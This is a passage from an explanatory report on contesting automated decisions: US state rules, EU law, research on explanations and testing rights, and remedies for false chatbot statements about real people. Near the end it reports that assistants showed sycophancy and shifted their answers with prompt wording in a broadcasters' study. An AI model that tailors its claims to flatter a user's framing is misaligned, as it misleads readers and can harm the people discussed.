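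*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares broader rules from two states that take effect on January 1, 2027. California's rules cover decisions about finance, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, but only when software replaces or "substantially replaces" human judgment. They also apply only to businesses above a certain size, such as those with about $28 million in annual revenue or personal data on 100,000 consumers or households.

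A California business must tell people before it uses such a system, and explain how the system works and what happens if they opt out. It must either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. People can also request the output and an explanation of how the business used it. The business generally has 45 days to answer and can extend this to 90. California's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rules.

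Employers and colleges do not have to offer the opt-out or the appeal if they use a tool solely to assess a candidate's ability and the tool does so without unlawful discrimination. The exception assumes that the tool works, but a rejected candidate may want to dispute that.

Colorado's law has a lower threshold. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), software need only "materially influence" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law covers the same fields as California's, plus insurance and essential government services. A notice on a website is enough to inform people in advance. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and explain the person's rights.

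The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and can request "meaningful human review", which the law defines unusually well. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not simply default to that output. People can't demand that scores, predictions or opinions be corrected. The loan applicant could therefore have the debt corrected but not the 62 percent figure, though a reviewer could decide to ignore that figure.

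Companies owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that Colorado's Department of Law partly defined in rules adopted on November 19, 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the factors include the possible harm to the consumer, the cost, and whether a review is technically feasible and qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. A lender that turns down thousands of $300 loans might be able to justify refusing reviews, but one that turns down mortgages should find it much harder.

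The law has large exceptions, including fraud prevention, most healthcare organisations that federal privacy law covers, and many insurers' decisions. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law does not think the law applies to state and local governments, although it lists public benefits as a covered service. A Colorado version of Michigan's fraud system would probably fall outside the law, both because it would be used to prevent fraud and because the state would run it.

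### What Colorado gave up

Colorado's new law replaced one from 2024 that never took effect. The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact. It would also have given people a right to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The new law keeps a version of the individual rights but drops the duty to look for problems across the whole system. National Law Review (2026) calls the result "narrower and more practical".

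The new law is certainly cheaper for companies, and a rejected applicant may find a letter with reasons more useful than a risk assessment she will never read. But individual rights help only the people who use them. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people and 30 ask for a review, the company can comply fully by correcting those 30 decisions and leaving the other 970 in place. The old law would at least have required someone to look for a pattern in the rejections.

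Enforcement is also limited. Individuals cannot sue under the new law, although they can still use existing discrimination law. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review requirements. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

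Even this limited enforcement is on hold. The AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that an April court order bars the attorney general from pursuing violations of either law that occur at any time until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that request, though Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) cautions that it may not. If xAI files and the court takes until March to rule, a company that ignores a request for review in January may never face a penalty.

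### Comparing the rights

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban classify rights to contest into four types, based on whether the law sets out a detailed procedure or only a general standard, and whether it gives the person only a process or also substantive grounds on which to win.

| Law | Trigger | Must someone reconsider the decision? | Procedure | Grounds for winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
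| GDPR Article 22 | Significant decision by software alone | Yes, if the automation rests on contract or consent | General | None specified |
| AI Act Article 86 | Significant decision based on a listed system's output | No | General | None |
| Digital Services Act | Platform removes or restricts content, or rejects a report about it | Yes, with an outside body available | Detailed | The content breaks neither the law nor the platform's terms |
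| UK Act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes | General | None specified |
| US credit laws | Refusal of credit; error in a credit report | No, but the agency must investigate the data | Detailed | The data are wrong or unverifiable |
| California | Software replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Yes, unless the business offers an opt-out or is exempt | Fairly detailed | None specified |
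| Colorado | Software materially influences a decision that goes against someone | Yes, where commercially reasonable | Fairly detailed | Wrong data; none specified for the decision |

Detailed procedures are easier to enforce than general standards, since anyone can tell whether an agency missed a 30-day deadline. A general standard can adapt to a mortgage as well as a phone contract, but it leaves people arguing about what they are owed. The grounds on which a person can contest a decision matter just as much. An American credit agency must delete a disputed debt it can't verify, whatever it thinks of the applicant. A European bank must let an applicant make her case to a human reviewer, but if the reviewer considers it honestly and refuses her again, the bank has probably met its obligations under Article 22 of the GDPR. To challenge the refusal further, she needs another legal basis,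 such as the GDPR's separate right to correct inaccurate data or a ban on discrimination.

She would be best off with both a right to correct the data and a right to reopen the decision. The EU and Colorado come closest to offering this, since each lets her do both after a refusal.

### The loan officer who almost always agrees

Several of these rights do not apply if a human makes the decision, which gives companies a reason to involve one. Suppose the bank's loan officer sees the model's recommendation on 200 applications a day and follows it in 198 of them. In a seven-hour day, she has about two minutes for each. She refuses the applicant, and the bank argues that Article 22 does not apply because she made the decision.

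The bank would probably lose that argument in the EU. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court rejected a similar defence from Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts, because humans had played little more than a symbolic part in those decisions. If the score comes from an outside agency and the bank relies on it heavily, the score itself counts as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling, and what the officer does afterwards hardly matters. The argument is also irrelevant under the consumer credit directive, which requires only that the credit check involve automated processing, as this one plainly does.

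The test in British law is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and the bank must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Spending two minutes on each file looks like weak evidence of such involvement, but ministers can define the phrase by regulation and could make the test easier or harder to meet. In the United States, the federal credit laws apply whether or not the officer reviews the file carefully.

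California's rules are more vulnerable to nominal human review. A human reviewer counts if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The rules set no condition on how often she agrees with the output. The bank could train the officer, give her the authority and put the whole file on her screen. The case would then depend on whether she actually analyses the output and the file in two minutes, which is difficult for an applicant to find out.

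Colorado's lower threshold covers this case more easily, because the recommendation only has to influence the officer. An interim October draft of the state's rules went further. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that the draft presumed influence whenever a decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it, unless the company proved otherwise. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some participants at a hearing that month objected that a human and a machine can reach the same answer independently. They wanted the test to depend on whether the human had relied on the software.

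A high rate of agreement does not prove that the officer approves the model's recommendations without reviewing them. If the model is good, a careful officer will agree with it most of the time. The bank could find out by secretly reversing the recommendation in 50 clear-cut files and checking her decisions before they take effect. Correcting 45 of them would show that she is reading the files, while correcting only two would show that she is following the model. The presumption is still reasonable, because only the bank can run this test or look up how long she spends on each file.

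The same problem can recur when the applicant asks for a review. Colorado forbids the reviewer from defaulting to the output, but a bank could assign the review to a colleague who also has two minutes per file and agrees with the output 99 percent of the time. The GDPR requires the bank to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a European regulator could demand those figures. The applicant would see only a second letter saying that an employee had looked at her case and upheld the refusal.

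## What does a person need in order to contest a decision successfully?

A letter upholding a loan refusal doesn't help the applicant unless she can find out what the bank got wrong and prove it. Three papers from 2026 argue that to do this she usually needs more than a good explanation of the decision, which many researchers have assumed would be enough. For example, she may need access to the data about her and a way to test the model. She also needs someone at the bank who will look at what she finds and has the power to act on it.

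### What an explanation can show

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made an influential case for *counterfactual explanations*, which describe how a person's data would have to differ for the result to change. They argued that these explanations would help people contest decisions. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. The bank can do this without revealing how its model works, and she needs no training to understand the explanation. In 2018 Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas described how people could find mistakes by comparing explanations with common sense. For example, if asking for a bigger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, the model is probably faulty.

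Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit records. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This is plainly odd, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, because the mistake may be that the model would approve the larger loan.

To make the point precise, the paper separates two meanings of "correct". A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so a decision is *normatively correct* if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. Nobody knows this in advance, so the bank sets a threshold τ. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it follows this rule:

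approve if p(x) > τ, otherwise refuse

Here x is the applicant's accurate data on the features the bank uses, and p(x) is the true chance that someone with those data repays. If 100 people each have a 60 percent chance of repaying and the threshold is 70 percent, refusing them all is epistemically correct, but about 60 of the refusals are normatively wrong because those people would have repaid. In practice, the bank relies on a model's estimate of p and the data it has on file, and either can be wrong. Both definitions take the bank's aims and threshold as given, though people can object to those too.

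In one of the paper's artificial examples, the threshold is 50 percent. One applicant has a true chance of 20 percent, but the model estimates 40 percent, so the bank refuses her. A very similar applicant has a true chance of 26 percent, but the model estimates 52 percent, so the bank approves him. A counterfactual explanation would show her this nearby approval, and she could fairly object that the bank should treat such similar people alike, but the correct way to do so is to refuse them both, since both true chances are below the threshold.

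Two other popular methods have the same weakness. *LIME* tries the model on many small variations of a person's data and reports which way each feature pushes the score. It can reveal that the score falls as income rises, which conflicts with common sense, but the score may still be on the right side of the threshold for everyone with similar data. *Anchors* looks for a simple rule that settles the result for similar cases, such as refusing almost anyone who wants more than 31 months to repay. If an applicant knows that people with large savings should get such loans, she can show that the model is wrong about some people, but she may not be one of them. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when common sense is right, these conflicts establish only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant, and almost every model makes errors somewhere.

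Counterfactuals are much more useful for contesting discrimination, a ground that Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine that a company rejects Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he had been white. The second fact gives him grounds for a challenge, regardless of how well he would have done the job. But the company is likely to tell him only about the experience, because the usual methods are designed to find small changes, preferably to features that people can alter. That suits someone who wants to do better next time, but a person contesting a decision often needs to know about features they can't alter, such as race or age.

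### Three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by a bank's own standards, should persuade it to reverse a decision. The loan applicant, whose model score was 62 when the bank required 70, could use any of them.

The simplest ground for contesting a decision is wrong data, such as the other woman's $8,000 debt in the applicant's file. Without that debt, the same model scores the applicant at 74. This argument assumes that the model is right, which the bank can hardly deny while it relies on the model. To make the argument, the applicant needs to see her file and find out what her corrected score would be. The paper recommends *what-if access*, which would let her enter different data and see the result.

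An explanation is an unreliable way to find errors in the data behind a decision. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her what ratio it requires, she will notice that hers is already low enough. If it tells her instead that a larger deposit would have helped, she will not discover the mistake. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct is easier and more reliable.

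The second kind of evidence is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models disagree about a person. Building a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose the bank retrains its model 20 times with different choices, and all the versions predict past repayments about equally well. Seven score the applicant above 70 and 13 below. Whichever decision is correct, at least seven of the 20 models get her case wrong. In general:

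chance that a randomly chosen model decides wrongly ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

For her the figure is at least 35 percent, so she can say that the bank's decision depended partly on luck. She can't conclude that her refusal has a 35 percent chance of being wrong. If her true chance of repaying is 65 percent, the 13 models that refused her are right and the seven that approved her are wrong. Agreement among the models would not prove much either, since they were all trained on the same records.

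The third kind is evidence that the model didn't use. Suppose the debt really is hers and 62 is the right score for the data the bank used, but she has just signed a contract for a better-paid job, and 80 percent of people with her score and such a contract repay. The refusal was correct given the bank's data, but the contract makes it incorrect. The bank probably has no figures for people like her, so she has to persuade a human to depart from the score.

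The paper supports this ground with a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided the estimates are accurate. The proof works for a threshold of 50 percent but not for the bank's threshold of 70 percent. Suppose 100 people each seem to have a 75 percent chance of repaying. The bank approves them all, and 25 default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have an 82 percent chance and the other 50 have a 68 percent chance. The bank now refuses the second group, including 34 people who would have repaid. Nine people in the first group default, so wrong decisions rise from 25 to 43.

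The bank still gains, because its 70 percent threshold implies that a default costs it seven-thirds as much as turning away a good borrower. If a default costs seven units and a wrongful refusal costs three, the bank's losses fall from 175 to 165. More evidence therefore helps the bank, but it can also lead to more wrongful refusals, which is a reason to let applicants decide what to add rather than let banks collect everything they can.

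### Would disagreement unsettle too many decisions?

If disagreement among models were enough to reverse a refusal, a bank might have to reverse many. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score 70 or more. Its 10,000 applicants have scores spread evenly between 50 and 100, and equally good models can differ by up to five points either way. About 2,000 applicants score between 65 and 75, so some models would approve them and others would refuse them. The bank refuses about 1,000 of them. Reversing those refusals would in effect lower the threshold to 65, and applicants who score between 60 and 65 would then have the same complaint.

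The bank could average the 20 models and use the result for everybody. This would remove some of the luck, but the bank would still refuse an applicant whose average is 69, and the evidence about her would be no stronger than before.

A better solution is to treat disagreement among the models as a reason to review the decision. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. Disagreement from seven of the 20 models should be enough to start a review. The loan officer would then look for information that settles the case, such as the job contract, and could still refuse the loan. If half of the 1,000 people asked for a review and each review took 30 minutes, the bank would need 250 hours of staff time. That is affordable for mortgages but would be hard to justify for loans of a few hundred dollars.

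The bank could also manipulate this evidence by choosing 20 models that agree. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the models at random, without regard to the applicant's data. They acknowledge that training several models and answering everyone's evidence could be expensive, but reply that an organisation that can't support people who contest its decisions should perhaps not automate them. This argument is persuasive for decisions about someone's home or income, but less so where a human would have decided just as hastily.

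### A right to test the system

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a broader set of *evidentiary rights*, which would let people check the data, compare their treatment with other people's, and test the system. Stewart starts from five ways a challenge can fail, of which explanations solve only the first. People may get no explanation, or get one they can't verify. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or face a reviewer who follows no clear standard. They may also win, but nobody corrects the mistake.

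Under the proposal, someone who received an unfavourable decision would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the decision, and would reveal scores but not the model's workings. Stewart's example is Maria, who is 58 and scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. It might argue, for example, that the system treated the later date as a sign of more up-to-date training, and a reviewer could judge whether that was a good enough reason.

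Stewart also analysed 168 legal disputes over automated decisions from 19 countries. In the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those without it won one of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Four people received detailed explanations but no other evidence, and all four lost.

These figures can't show that access causes success, as Stewart accepts. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and government agencies, which tend to win, can usually obtain the evidence they want. The count of cases without access is also inconsistent, with 11 in one table and 13 in another. The definition of access is a more basic problem. Stewart, who coded all the cases alone, recorded borderline cases as partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Plaintiffs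 who can do that already have a better case, so some of the link between access and success comes from the definition. Six cases against online platforms also failed despite full access, which Stewart attributes to the platforms' legal immunity.

Stewart expects many people to run the tests without a lawyer, but Huang and Grote doubt that most would know what to test. They imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a model rates as high-risk for chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the prediction is reasonable for most vegans. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron. To see that the reasoning behind the prediction doesn't fit him, he has to understand how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

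Discrimination can also be hard to test for. A company might reject a woman of colour who would have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or a man of colour. Checking every combination of five characteristics would take 31 of her 50 queries. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help people choose their queries, as a doctor helps a patient work out which habits might explain a headache. Stewart similarly proposes standard tests that need only 10 to 15 queries, and publicly funded help for people who need it. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that people ask for help in understanding and contesting decisions, and want to know who is responsible.

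The main objections to testing concern gaming and trade secrets. An applicant who discovers which answers raise her score could give those answers next time, and someone with enough scores could reconstruct the model. The limit of 50 queries helps, but 1,000 rejected applicants who pooled their queries would have 50,000. A regulator can't simply ban pooling, because people would also need to compare results to find a pattern of discrimination. For fraud detection, where gaming is most dangerous, Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run the tests.

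Companies could cheat too, by building a system that recognises test queries and behaves well only on those. Stewart compares this to fraud in car emissions tests and recommends unannounced checks by regulators.

The cost is uncertain. Stewart notes that Americans dispute about 8 million credit-report entries a year, at a cost of $5 to $10 each, and estimates that a testing system would add less than 10 percent to the cost of running an automated system. A case worker's time would cost much more than $10 per person, so this estimate is probably more accurate for the standard tests than for the difficult cases.

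### Notice, records and a way to object

Evidence helps a person only if the organisation has a process for considering it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises an earlier model of such a process by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues. In that model, the organisation tells the person about the decision and her right to contest it, explains the decision, and gives her a way to start a review. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) adds practical detail for US government systems, based on a workshop of officials, companies, researchers and advocates.

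They recommend that the notice tell a person that software played a part, how it reached the decision, and what she must show to contest it. They also want agencies to announce a system publicly before they adopt it, so that advocates can object before it harms anyone. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) similarly argues that people need to know why an organisation built and used a system, since they may want to contest that choice. An unemployed worker in Michigan could have objected to the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud only if somebody had told her about it.

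The organisation must also be able to reproduce the decision. If the bank updates its model in March and the applicant objects in April, rerunning her file tests a different model from the one the bank used to refuse her. Landau and colleagues therefore recommend thorough records and version control, so that the same inputs give the same output when the decision is challenged. Stewart would require companies to keep logs for three years and would count a missing record against the company, since it could otherwise benefit from deleting evidence.

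Many people never object. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal did not know how, and others expected no reply. Some of those who did appeal had received notice of their right to appeal but no instructions.

A better appeal form may not be enough to change this. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment in which people faced an unfavourable moderation decision and could use different kinds of appeal. None of the designs made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. According to *AppealMod* (2023), people who could write an explanation used it to defend what they had done, add context and question the platform's rules. People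 can't question the rules on a form that only lets them say whether the software misread a post.

When appeals are easy to file, they can overwhelm the people who review them, and AI makes it easy to write thousands. *AppealMod* describes a system that deliberately adds effort by asking users for more information before a moderator sees their appeal. The extra questions discourage people who aren't serious and give moderators more to work with, but they also discourage people who read poorly, speak another language or have no time. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes already struggle with confusing paperwork and rarely have a lawyer. Extra effort is therefore more acceptable in appeals over deleted posts than in appeals over lost benefits.

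### Should the decision take effect during the review?

A successful challenge may come too late if the organisation has already cut off someone's income. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) scores systems on eight properties, including protection from harm and retaliation during a challenge. The score records whether such protection exists, not how much it covers, so a system that only forbids retaliation might get the same mark as one that keeps paying benefits.

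Suspending a decision during an appeal costs money when the decision was right. Suppose an agency stops benefits of $300 a week, 100 people appeal, and each appeal takes ten weeks. Twenty of them are entitled to the money. If the agency keeps paying everyone during the appeals, it gives $240,000 to the 80 people who are not entitled to it, whereas stopping all the payments withholds $60,000 from the 20 who are.

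The first sum is larger, and automatic suspension would encourage people to file hopeless appeals. But the agency can try to recover overpayments, while someone who loses her home after ten weeks without income can't get it back with $3,000 paid later. It is therefore usually better to continue payments that provide basic income. Suspension is even easier to justify when the agency demands money from a person, as happened to Grant Bauserman in Michigan, because the agency can wait to collect it. Faster reviews help in both situations. Halving the wait would halve both the $240,000 and the $60,000.

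Some decisions can't safely be suspended during an appeal. If software blocks a bank transfer as probable fraud, releasing the money while the customer appeals would defeat the purpose of the block. The bank could instead hold the transfer and review it within hours.

### A reviewer who can disagree

Human review works only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree with the software. Ben Green, who studies technology policy, examined policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect. The Michigan investigators, for example, let thousands of unfounded accusations stand. Studies disagree about whether explaining a recommendation helps people notice when it is wrong.

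Suppose 100 people appeal and the original decision was wrong in 40 of their cases. A reviewer who studies each file without first seeing the software's score finds 30 of the errors. If she sees the score first and follows it in half of those 30 cases, she corrects only 15.

An organisation could reduce this risk by hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision. It could test whether this works by delaying the score in a random half of appeals and having experts check a sample from each half. The delay initially withholds useful information from the reviewer, but she can still consult the score before making her final decision.

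The reviewer also needs information that the software did not use. Landau and colleagues argue that if the law promises medically necessary treatment, a patient must be able to show necessity with evidence that was not part of the program's calculation. A reviewer who only checks that the program ran correctly can't consider such evidence. Landau and colleagues also recommend that agencies train the officials who decide appeals to recognise the risks of automated systems. Contractors should not be able to use trade secrets to block a challenge. An agency can enforce this most easily by writing it into the contract before it buys the system.

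The presence of a human may not reassure the public. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that being able to contest a decision made the process seem fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) interprets this to mean that oversight alone may not be enough. The finding about contesting decisions conflicts with the experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, where appeals did not help. The two studies used different settings, and people may expect more from an appeal to a lender than from one to a social network. Neither experiment measured whether appeals corrected wrong decisions. This matters more than how fair the process seems, because an organisation could make people feel heard and still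 reject every appeal.

### Reasons and remedies

The reviewer's reply should address the evidence the person submitted. If the applicant sends her job contract and the bank replies only "we have reviewed your case and our decision stands", she can't tell whether anybody read it. More usefully, the bank might explain that the contract includes a six-month trial period and offer to reconsider once she has completed it. She could then correct the bank if it had misread the contract.

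The outcome of a challenge can depend on who has to prove what. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to show that its decision was fair and lawful, since the operator has the model and the records. But if every objection triggered that duty, a bank would have to defend thousands of sound lending decisions in detail. A reasonable compromise follows from Huang and Grote's lower standard of evidence. The applicant would have to show only a serious possibility of error, for example by pointing to a debt under someone else's name, and the bank would then have to justify the refusal or withdraw it.

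If a person wins, the remedy should put her as close as possible to where a correct decision would have left her. For the loan applicant, that means deleting the false debt, reconsidering the loan, and offering the interest rate available when she first applied. If the bank passed the refusal or the debt to anyone else, it should send them the correction too. Otherwise she may have to contest the same mistake again at another bank.

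## How can someone contest a false statement made by an AI system?

A false statement by a chatbot can be hard to contest because the chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks, and the wording depends on the question, the earlier conversation and chance. A refused loan applicant can ask the bank to reopen her file, but an accountant whom a chatbot has falsely described as a convicted thief has no such file. Suppose the chatbot makes the accusation in 5 percent of its answers about her. If a company employee checks her complaint by asking ten times, there is a 60 percent chance that he never sees the accusation, and he may conclude in good faith that nothing is wrong.

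The subject of a false statement may not have seen it. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. People who read the claim before contacting Wolf River had no reason to tell the company why they went elsewhere.

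Anyone who finds a false statement made by an AI system should save it before complaining. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, recommends keeping a screenshot, the date, the name of the product, the exact question and a link to the conversation if there is one. This record gives both sides the same text to refer to, but it doesn't show how many other people read something similar.

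### The broadcasters' study

The best-known measurement of false or badly sourced answers concerns news, not private individuals. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), 22 public broadcasters working with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025 and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, and included attributing false claims to broadcasters that had never made them. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with less than 25 percent for each of the other three.

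ASIS International reports that 81 percent of answers had some problem, counting minor ones. On questions about BBC news, the share with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier BBC study to 37 percent.

The 45 percent can include answers that are true but badly sourced, so it is not a rate of false statements. The judges also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for readers, and the models have changed since. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would help because a single round goes out of date within months.

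In the study's accompanying toolkit, EBU and BBC list "inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording", including sycophancy, as a type of error. This matters especially to people who want to contest a statement, because a user who asks whether the accountant is a thief may get a worse answer about her than one who asks where she works.

### Asking for a correction under data protection law

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). He was most frightened that somebody might read the answer and believe it (Euronews, 2025).

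The European campaign group noyb took Holmen's case to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and obliges organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. The right to accurate data is separate from the right to contest an automated decision, so Holmen didn't have to show that anyone had made a decision about him.

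OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved by adding web search. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* reports that noyb agreed that web search had stopped the falsehoods about Holmen. The two sides disagree about whether that is enough. If the model would still produce the false murder claim whenever it answered without searching, OpenAI has hidden the error rather than corrected it.

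An earlier noyb complaint, filed in Austria in 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, only block it, which would also have suppressed other information about him.

OpenAI now has a form for contesting false statements. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that people may be able to stop inaccurate information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. According to 報新聞, they don't need an account, but they must explain what is wrong and prove their identity, and OpenAI decides case by case. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, notes that under OpenAI's privacy policy, correction depends on what is technically possible with its models.

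### What the company can change

*Blocking a name* is the quickest remedy. ChatGPT's answers falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed a bribery scandal, as having gone to prison for it. 報新聞 reports that after his lawyers wrote to OpenAI, newer versions described him correctly, while older ones returned an error message when asked about him. A block stops the false statement for anyone who types the name, but also every true one, including those about other people with the same name. It also fails if the user misspells the name or asks about "the mayor in the bribery case". The company could instead filter out only answers that link the accountant to theft. This leaves her true biography available, but the filter has to recognise every way of phrasing the accusation.

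*Correcting the source* works when an assistant bases its answer on a web search. If a local newspaper confused the accountant with a thief, persuading it to correct the article may correct several companies' assistants at once. But often the sources are accurate and the assistant misreads them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes a man who is suing Google and X over answers saying that a court had found him responsible for fraud. US regulators had accused him of fraud, but the court ruled against him only for failing to register a securities offering. The published documents are accurate, so he can't ask anyone to correct them.

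*Editing the model* means changing the numbers inside it that produce a particular answer. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues showed that a small change to one layer could make a language model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Such an edit can leave related answers unchanged. A model edited to say that the accountant has no conviction might still name her when asked for examples of accountants who stole from clients. The developer can also *retrain* the model on many correct examples, which covers more phrasings but costs more and can change unrelated answers.

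*Unlearning* is meant to make a model behave as though it had never been trained on certain documents. The most thorough method is to retrain the model from scratch without them, but this is too expensive to do for each complaint. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model until it no longer reproduces the material, though the material may still be recoverable. In 2023, Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal attacked an older open model after edits meant to delete facts from it, and recovered the facts 38 percent of the time.

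Unlearning suits a true but private fact, such as an old address. It is poorly suited to cases like Holmen's, where the model probably had almost no information about the person and made up a plausible story, so there may be no document to unlearn. Training the model to decline to answer when it has too little information would be more useful. The large differences between models' guessing rates show that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing.

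None of these methods guarantees that the statement will not return. Suppose the company fixes the accountant's problem, asks 100 questions about her and gets 100 clean answers. The true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, because a model with that rate would pass this test about one time in twenty. At that rate, 10,000 questions about her a year would produce about 300 false accusations. The rate could be even higher if the public's questions differ from the company's. The error may also return in the next version of the model, unless the company keeps her case in its tests and repeats them before every release. A correction by one company also leaves other companies' models unchanged.

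### Walters and the sceptical reader

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. The summary falsely included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, in the first American judgment on such a claim.

Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court ruled against Walters for three independent reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown that he suffered any damage. On fault, OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, according to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*.

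Warnings were central to OpenAI's defence. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argued that the answer was obviously wrong and that Riehl had checked it at once. Riehl had seen a message from ChatGPT that it could not open the link he gave it. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* notes that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters replied that OpenAI was "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on a rumour after admitting it may be untrue (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025)).

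Walters had a point about disclaimers in general, but his case was unusually poorly suited to making it. The only person shown to have read the false statement was a journalist who sat on the group's board, knew that chatbots invent things and didn't believe the accusation. The ruling is therefore a weak guide to cases where an ordinary customer reads an accusation and acts on it.

### Starbuck and what the company already knew

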